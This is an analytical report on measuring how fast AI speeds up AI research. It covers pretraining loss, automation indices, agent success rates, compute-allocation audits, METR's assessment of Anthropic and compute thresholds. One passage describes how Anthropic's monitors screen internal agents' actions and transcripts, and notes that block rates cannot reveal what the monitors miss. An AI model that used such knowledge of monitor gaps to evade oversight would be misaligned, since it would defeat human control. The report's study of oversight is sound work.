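- figures on how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much people remain involved

Evaluators working inside the companies would check unreleased models. Companies would also wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for research on AI capabilities, to allow time for testing.

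### What supports loss as a measure

OpenAI gave o3 extensive reasoning training and GPT-4.5 none, so the two models differ in more than pretraining loss. GPT-4o also had no reasoning training, and GPT-4.5 beat it by 10 points, as GPT-4.5's lower loss would suggest. Loss seems to work better as a measure when companies give the models similar post-training.

The recent Claude models support this. The table gives Anthropic's figures as 机器之心 reports them, from the highest loss to the lowest, with a dash where the report gives no score:

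| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

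From Fable 5 onwards, ranking the seven models by loss gives almost the same order as ranking them by score. The one exception is the internal model from August, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower. The similar order does not prove that lower loss caused the higher scores, because everything about these models is improving at once, as thezvi points out about OpenAI's mathematics results.

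A company can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, while it can still decide how to train the model further. A METR employee, posting in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, doubted that loss was exactly the right measure for a limit but thought it was much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

Larsen and colleagues would welcome a limit on loss despite its gaps, and think companies could add other limits later. They worry more about algorithms that companies discover but cannot use while the limit applies. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, those discoveries could produce a sudden jump in capability. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers, in which case a limit on loss would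 come too late to prevent such a system.

The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests, since Pachocki also wants other measurements and Kaplan wants to keep tracking loss. The remaining question is whether loss should be used to set a binding limit. Both the reinforcement-learning results and the ways of raising measured loss imply that a low loss is better evidence of a strong model than a high loss is of a weak one. This matters little for an early warning, but a binding limit has to assume that models with loss above it are weak enough to be safe. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) argues that the share of development work done by AI and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

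### Is the curve's shape real?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss may have produced the shape of its loss curve, according to thezvi. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, noting that OpenAI acknowledges having little test data. A small test set makes each loss figure less certain, but every model predicts the same text, so much of the error should cancel in comparisons between models.

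A change of tokenizer could distort the series more. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o, and some readers worry that the series does not correct for it. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a 5% higher loss per token. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then correspond to 0.861 on GPT-4's scale. The almost flat stretch after GPT-4 would hide a real improvement, and the recent acceleration would look larger than it was. The steep decline in 2026 could itself be an artefact of tokenization only if OpenAI had changed its tokenizer again.

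Familiarity with the text is another possible explanation. Later models may have trained on other code in the same style, or on public software that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. Microsoft's result is some evidence against this. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same code and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the GPT-5.6 Sol base model. Microsoft presumably did not train MAI-2 on OpenAI's internal code, so a model can apparently reach a similar loss without special familiarity with the code.

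According to 机器之心, METR found no acceleration of similar size in the capability index. The loss curve could still be right. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, post-training greatly improved OpenAI's models while pretraining loss hardly changed, so the index was already rising quickly when the decline in loss sped up.

### Why the companies' curves cannot be compared

GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, but these figures can't be compared directly because, as Faisal reports, each company uses its own data and units. Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of the curves. The difference in units alone could account for the gap. For example, if Anthropic's figure were an average per byte, it would equal about 0.95 per token at four bytes per token.

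Loss fell by 23% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2. Percentages remove the difference in units, but the lowest achievable loss may still differ between the two texts. The same percentage fall is a greater achievement when less of the loss is avoidable.

The usual repair for different tokenizers is to measure loss per byte instead of per token. A byte is a unit of computer storage, and each English letter normally takes up one. The formula is:

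bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Suppose that two models process the same 1,200 bytes of text. One uses tokens that average 4 bytes, and the other uses tokens that average 3 bytes:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 300 | 400 |
| Loss per token | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Perplexity | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Total loss | 228 | 228 |
| Bits per byte | 0.27 | 0.27 |

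Both models predict the text equally well. The second has lower loss and perplexity only because it makes more predictions, each covering less text. Microsoft's figure needed no conversion because MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer, but Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that companies may need bits per byte for future comparisons.

The conversion is standard practice in research. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a collection of texts for measuring loss, recommends using one tokenizer for every model where possible and bits per byte otherwise. It also fixes how testers present the text, because joining documents or overlapping sections of a long document changes how much earlier text the model can use, and therefore the loss.

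### Choosing and protecting the test text

A comparison in bits per byte still depends on which text is used. Suppose model P needs 0.30 bits per byte for code and 0.80 for news, while model Q needs 0.34 and 0.74. If the test is half code and half news, Q does slightly better, at 0.54 against 0.55. If the test is three-quarters code, P does better, at 0.425 against 0.44.

*Paloma* covers 585 kinds of text, from newspaper websites to programming languages. Magnusson and colleagues found that larger models did better on almost all of them, but by very different amounts. OpenAI's use of code creates a similar problem with older models. Pachocki says that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. A shared measure would probably need separate results for several kinds of text, and comparing languages would need particular care because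 a Chinese character usually takes three bytes.

Contamination also makes loss misleadingly low. Removing exact copies of whole test documents from the training data is not enough, because a web page may quote a long passage from a test document. Magnusson and colleagues therefore remove any training text that shares passages with the test documents. Outsiders cannot check whether a company has done this if its training data are secret.

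Keeping the test text private helps, but outsiders then cannot examine it, as with private benchmarks. OpenAI's codebase is an especially awkward standard because rivals need OpenAI's permission to use it, and OpenAI may know the material better than they do. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily prepare a common dataset. That body would also need access to the version of each model from before post-training, which companies rarely release, or it would have to trust companies to run the test themselves.

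Using newly written text would solve much of the problem of models having already trained on the test text, but only until the next models trained on it. If the text were replaced each year, results from different years would not be comparable unless companies retested their old pretrained models on the new text. New text may also contain more AI writing, which the models that wrote it could find easier to predict.

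Companies that refused to share a test might still be able to relate their figures statistically. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) found that researchers can predict a model's loss on one dataset from its loss on another, and relate the losses of models trained on very different data, even when one training set is all code and another contains none. A company could measure several models' losses on both its private text and a public text, then publish the relationship between the two, though readers would still have to trust its private measurements.

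## What companies report about AI research and the use of their compute

Training compute, benchmark scores and pretraining loss describe a finished model but leave out how a company uses its models to build the next ones. The public also sees models late, if at all. METR learned of three unreleased models at Anthropic whose training had ended between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had reported that its progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, but METR put the figure at 1.9 because it included the unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

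Training totals usually leave out experiments, and they leave out the computing used by AI agents that write code or run tests for researchers. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of agent computing a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. Both figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, so the cost to the company is presumably lower.

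*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) argued that benchmarks may not show how far AI has automated research in practice. Benchmarks also can't show whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, or whether people can still oversee the research as it gets faster. The paper proposed tracking these things directly, with measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. By November, both Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing internal figures of this kind.

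### Anthropic's three measurements

#### Research led by Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which grades research work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no role, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

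In August, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* None was at AL5. Claude took part at AL3 or above in more than 90% of the work, including the 26% at AL4, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Roughly two-thirds of the work was therefore at AL3, meaning Claude did large parts of it under close direction.

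The denominator is the research work that Anthropic could measure from Slack messages and other internal records. Any such share also depends on the unit used to measure work. If a team has ten tasks that would each take a person an hour and one that would take 30 hours, and AI leads only the short ones, it leads 91% of the tasks but 25% of the hours. The share can also rise without AI replacing anyone, if researchers start asking AI for extra analyses that they would never have done by hand.

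Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges companies have no standard way to make such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

#### Oversight of agents

In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic reports how much of their activity it monitors, how quickly it does so, and how often the monitors raise an alarm.

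An online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that month, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A separate system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for more automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person.

The two alarm rates have different denominators, because one is a share of decisions and the other is a share of transcripts, which can contain many decisions. Neither rate measures how much misbehaviour the monitors miss, so a low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor is weak. To show which, Anthropic would also need to publish how often its monitors catch bad actions that testers have planted.

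#### Compute for safety

Anthropic calculated that 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety work. Safety work includes alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of how models work internally), according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). It accounted for about 12% of the compute used for research driven by AI.

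The 6% is a share of Anthropic's computing excluding the computing that serves customers. It also covers only one week, and the share can change even when the safety teams' use stays the same. For example, if safety teams use 0.6 million out of 10 million chip-hours, their share is 6%. If a large training run then ends and the total falls to 6 million, their share rises to 10%. Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

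OpenAI reports that the number of documented workweeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through both new hires and staff who changed projects. This is a growth rate, so it does not show what share of OpenAI's research goes to safety. Neither company's figure can be converted into the other's.

### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI estimates how often AI agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

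Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates for broader categories between August and October, including 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

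For an earlier report from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents succeed at 40 of 100 tasks, fail at 40 and have uncertain outcomes on 20, this method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

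The success rates also include tasks completed with human help. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate for those tasks by more than half.

OpenAI also warns that part of the rise in the agents' success rate to 46% may come from changes in which tasks researchers give them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). Researchers who learn what agents do well can raise the rate by choosing tasks that suit them, even if the agents stay the same.

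The two OpenAI reports use different units for agent work. In August, the research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. In October, each researcher ran 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day. If researchers work five days a week, that is about 8 per human workday, so the increase was probably larger than the difference between the published figures.

None of these figures measures who comes up with research ideas, but OpenAI's researchers have given anecdotal accounts. The pretraining researchers said people came up with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher said that the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on post-training and safety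 monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

### Why 26% and 46% are not comparable

It would be a mistake to conclude from the two headline percentages that OpenAI has automated more of its research than Anthropic.

| | Anthropic's 26% | OpenAI's 46% |
|---|---|---|
| Out of what | All the AI research work it measured | Two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave to agents |
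| What counts | AI can do most of the task while a person supervises | The agent completes the task without help |
| Period | August 2026 | October 2026 |
| Earlier value | Below 1% in February | 23% in March |

Anthropic's figure is a share of work, while OpenAI's is a success rate. The two can even move in opposite directions. Take a hypothetical company that has 1,000 research tasks of equal length each month:

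| Month | Tasks given to agents | Completed unaided | Success rate | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 184 | 46% | 18% |
| Second, after researchers become more cautious | 200 | 140 | 70% | 14% |
| Third, after they become more ambitious | 800 | 280 | 35% | 28% |

In the third month, agents do the most work and have the lowest success rate. If both companies published how many tasks they gave to agents, how many of those the agents completed unaided, and the total amount of research work, readers could calculate both measures for each company.

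Simpler measures of output are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's researchers were running a record number of experiments each by August, but the company's compute had also grown a lot.

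### Compute allocation disclosures

A figure for one kind of workload can mislead if a company can move its compute to other workloads. On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips that OpenAI assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

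These numbers imply that the other models had been using about three times as much compute as the Astra-class ones, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Someone who saw only the Astra figure would have thought OpenAI had sharply reduced its research.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their total computing goes to each use, such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Independent auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland wants this mainly as a step towards slowing AI development, because a limit on research compute (10% of the total, for instance) is unenforceable if nobody can check how a company uses its chips. He considers publication desirable but less essential than the audit, though a public indicator would need both.

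To produce the figures, a company would start with a log of each job's purpose, the type and number of chips it used, and how long they ran. The company would assign each job to a category, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and add up each category. Auditors would check the totals before the company published them as shares of total compute.

#### Reclassifying one workload

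The published share can depend heavily on where the company puts a single job. Suppose its research used the following amounts of computing in one week:

| Workload | Million H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Pretraining a new model | 5.0 |
| Experiments to improve capabilities | 3.5 |
| Training the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 0.9 |
| Alignment and interpretability research | 0.4 |
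| Safety tests | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **10.0** |

If only the last two workloads count as safety, the safety share is 6%. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it safer, so the company could reasonably count that too. This would raise the share to 15% without any change in how the company used its compute. If the company keeps the narrow definition but adds 10 million hours of customer service to the denominator, the share falls to 3%.

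The shares also depend on how chips are weighted. If 4 million of the pretraining hours in the table came from NVIDIA's Rubin chips, weighted by 16-bit speed, weighting them by 8-bit speed instead would multiply them by Nesov's ratio of 2.2, to 8.8 million. Total research compute would rise to 14.8 million hours, and the safety share would fall from 6% to about 4%.

Auditors could confirm any of these shares as accurate under the definition used to calculate it. A company's figures would be comparable over time if it kept the same definition, and comparable with other companies' figures if they all used that definition. If companies also published the disputed categories separately, readers could reclassify the 0.9 million hours themselves.

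### Checking compute figures

Lifland divides verification into two parts. Auditors have to confirm that the computing they can see matches the company's account, and that there is no computing they cannot see. The first part resembles an ordinary financial audit. Auditors could compare the log with chip purchases and cloud bills, and check whether the company classified a sample of jobs correctly.

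If auditors checked 400 randomly chosen blocks of chip time and found 20 with the wrong label, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. Errors at that rate can greatly distort the reported size of a small category. If 5% of research compute had the wrong label, and all the errors moved compute into the safety category or all moved it out, a reported safety share of 6% could really be 1% or 11%.

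Financial records are most useful when they include quantities of compute. Auditors can check the log directly against a cloud bill that lists chip-hours. If they know only that the company spent $100 million, they have to guess the price per chip-hour. That money would buy 50 million H100-hours at $2 an hour but about 33 million at $3.

Electricity meter readings can be used to check the total. Epoch AI's power formula implies that a site drawing 100 megawatts for a week could supply about 12.2 million H100-hours. The formula assumes that cooling and other losses add 8% to the power the servers use. If they added 30%, the estimate would be about 17% lower.

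Converting chip-hours into operations adds a larger error. Those 12.2 million chip-hours would amount to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 50%. Metering also doesn't show whether an experiment was for safety or capabilities, so it can be used to check a company's total compute but not the shares used for each.

| Check | What it tests | Typical or illustrative error |
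|---|---|---|
| Comparing a count from the model with a count from the hardware | Training compute of one model | Factor of 1.4 on average, in the study by Erben and colleagues |
| Examining a sample of 400 blocks of chip time | Classification of workloads | About 2 points either way, at a 5% error rate |
| Dividing total spending by an assumed chip price | Chip-hours | 50% between $3 and $2 an hour |
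| Metering electricity | Chip-hours | 17% from cooling and other losses alone |
| Converting chip-hours to FLOP | Total operations | 67% between 30% and 50% utilisation |

These errors apply if the company keeps honest records. Deliberate misreporting would make them larger by an amount that is hard to estimate. The best protection is to use several independent kinds of evidence, since a false figure would have to agree with all of them to go undetected.

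### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest outside check of a developer's research so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free during the work.

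The evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 staff. METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls its access unprecedented but adds that Anthropic withheld some relevant information it considered too sensitive.

#### How much faster

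METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project made this judgement, based on several kinds of evidence.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval assumes METR chose the right method of analysis. Under other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

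The result was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first explanation would weaken the headline finding.

METR also lists reasons it might be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, on which AI has improved fastest, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, automating more research could speed up progress further.

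#### How much is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's speed has gone from 1 to 2, AI contributes 0.8 of that increase, and the company would be working at 1.2 without AI.

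Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls on Slack, users of the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the company by the same amount. For example, if AI makes 55% of the steps in a project 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project still takes about half as long as before.

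METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in.

### Judging a finding without its evidence

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

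Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. This is a real drawback, particularly if faster progress is the danger the assessment is meant to measure. But the same reasoning could justify withholding almost any important evidence about acceleration, and a company that benefits from secrecy should not be the only judge of how much is necessary.

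The assessment's finding that progress has sped up has some public support, including index scores that Kaplan published a month later for internal models. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, because estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Its causes are harder still to check, because Anthropic redacted much of the explanation. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have little basis for judging how long the acceleration might last.

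METR's record and incentives matter more when its evidence is secret. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, so the evidence apparently changed their minds, which counts in favour of the finding. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic in May, judging that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey was small and poorly framed. But METR relies on AI companies for access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

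A related review shows that outside access can add information even when much of the evidence stays private. In the public version of a risk report, Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup factor just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

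METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold at which it would treat the acceleration as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic could have raised that question without access to the private version of the report.

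A second reviewer with the same access as METR could test its judgement without making the evidence public. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see METR's full report. An official statistics body could also check a published figure against the underlying records, if it had the power to request them and staff who could interpret them.

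Anthropic had set out broader terms for outside evaluators before METR published the assessment. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would give six METR employees company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk teams. This arrangement is separate from the acceleration assessment. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Evaluators with the lowest level of access still need permission to publish.

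Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, which some experts see as a threat to the evaluators' independence. Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Without the architecture, evaluators may be unable to calculate training operations from a model's design, and would have to check the company's compute figures against the chips it used and the hours they ran.

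## Where aggregate figures mislead

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a figure even when auditors have confirmed that it is correct. A compute total does not show how well the developer used the compute, and an average does not show the individual scores. The errors below come from summarising, so they would remain even if every company reported honestly.

### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

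Pretraining took up 90–99% of a model's training compute when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, according to an article on compute-based policy by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. More compute then meant a larger model trained on more data, which reliably made the model more capable.

Each of OpenAI's GPT models had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI broke the pattern, but GPT-5 still scored 2.65 on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues used, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5. That difference equals about a year of progress, since the best models were gaining about 0.55 a year on that scale.

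#### Better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers can reach the same capability with less training compute. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate by assuming that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, since the models in a family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute behind a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

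e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

If the training compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later and about 4.6 × 10^22 after three years. The three-year figure is below the EU's lower threshold for general-purpose models.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because k comes from only 12 models. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, using Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold one, and the full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Over three years, a fourfold yearly gain compounds to 64-fold and a 20-fold gain to 8,000-fold. Ho and colleagues also assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, which they lacked the data to test. Writing a sixfold yearly reduction into a law would be unwise.

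Estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on the performance target. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. But *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) showed that this pace could vary about tenfold depending on whether the target was easy or difficult. Early methods could reach an easy target with some extra compute, so better algorithms saved little. Nearly all the progress on a difficult target is attributed to algorithms because early methods could barely reach it.

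#### Reinforcement learning

OpenAI's o1 probably used less than 10% more training compute than GPT-4o. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond at its high reasoning setting, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 50%. Epoch AI argues that using that extra compute for more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing.

The formula above gives a rough estimate of this gain. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1 scored 0.51 higher than GPT-4o. With their average k, a developer relying on pretraining alone would have needed about 21 times as much compute for the same improvement. The estimate is 13 times with the highest k and 70 times with the lowest. Part of the gain came from inference compute, because o1 also reasons for longer before it answers. Outsiders cannot be certain that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o.

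During reinforcement learning, the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%. This stage used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, so it raised total training compute by only about 20%.

#### Distillation and helper models

Much of a distilled model's ability can come from compute counted in the total of another model, the teacher it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute. Meta later distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger one, and Epoch AI describes the practice as increasingly standard among leading developers.

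Developers also train reward models, which grade the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. Training a reward model can take millions of sample answers, and Epoch AI says that regulators' compute counts leave this out. Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter as much as pretraining, though phi-4 is known for using an unusually large amount of synthetic data.

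#### Inference compute and tools

A model's training compute is fixed when training ends, but its performance can keep improving. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and about 10^16 to write 50,000. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one could not, although the training compute is the same for both. Tools have a similar effect. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model much better at programming by giving it access to files, databases and other software.

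A count of chips can be a poor guide to how much inference the world can do. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Agents also depend on chips' memory and on how fast chips exchange data, which FLOP/s does not measure.

### Why compute is still useful as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as a way to choose which models to examine. A developer can estimate compute before training and calculate it cheaply afterwards, and cloud companies can help verify it without revealing the model's design. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a threshold spares small developers.

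Heim and Koessler would use compute to trigger notification and testing, then let the test results determine which safety measures a company must take. Despite its own criticisms, Epoch AI reaches a similar position. It expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute, and a compute filter only has to find those models, not rank them.

Parts of Heim and Koessler's 2024 argument are out of date. They wanted to count only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and never more than about 14% in the cases they knew. Reinforcement learning has since exceeded that share. They also argued that a company could not easily evade a threshold, because using less compute would make its model weaker. This is true if the company keeps the same architecture and training method, but distilling a small model from a large one changes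 the method.

It is also unclear whether regulators should raise or lower a compute threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since less compute can now produce a dangerous model. But there are also reasons to raise it: better algorithms let smaller companies reach any fixed threshold, and regulators may learn that models of a certain size are harmless. Periodic updates are not enough when companies keep moving compute into new kinds of training, though Epoch AI notes that they would be if only pretraining algorithms were changing.

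On balance, the case for compute thresholds holds if the threshold is low and the duties are light. Developers of harmless models above the threshold have to do some paperwork and testing, but a dangerous model below it may get no official attention. Regulators also need another way to cover capable models with low training compute, such as the European Commission's power to designate them. The case for thresholds does not justify publishing compute as a measure of how capable a country's or company's models are.

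### The falling price of a given score

Prices have the same problem as compute, because one rate has to describe many different tasks. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 a question.

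How fast prices fall depends on the subject and on how long ago models first reached a given score. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. They fell 75-fold a year when models had just reached a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Work that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 next year at the headline rate, $13 at the fastest rate and $213 at the slowest.

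*The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in price for frontier models at 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites estimates for two mathematics tests, 24.5-fold for MATH 500 and 3.2-fold for AIME 2024, so rates can differ widely even within one subject.

Prices can fall for reasons other than better technology. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge extra for a new capability before competitors catch up. Nils Lehr, a reader of the article, objected that AI companies also sell at a loss, with investors covering the difference. Either could make the technology look as if it were improving faster than it is.

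Customers may not see the saving. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* observes that subscribers can feel their credits run out faster as companies release new models. The 13-fold rate can still be correct, because it applies to last year's level of performance and many customers want the performance of newer models.

The 13-fold and sixfold rates also measure different things, so multiplying them would not give an overall rate of AI progress. One is the price of running a model, which includes changes in chips and profit margins, and the other is the compute needed to train a model.

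### Which models are in the sample

A trend in AI capabilities can track either the best score so far or the average score of new models. Suppose that companies release two models in one year, scoring 140 and 130. The next year they release a large model that scores 154 and three small ones that each score 140. The best score rises by 14 points, but the average rises by only 8.5, from 135 to 143.5. A government that wants to know what the best systems can do needs the best score, because the average partly reflects how many small models companies chose to release.

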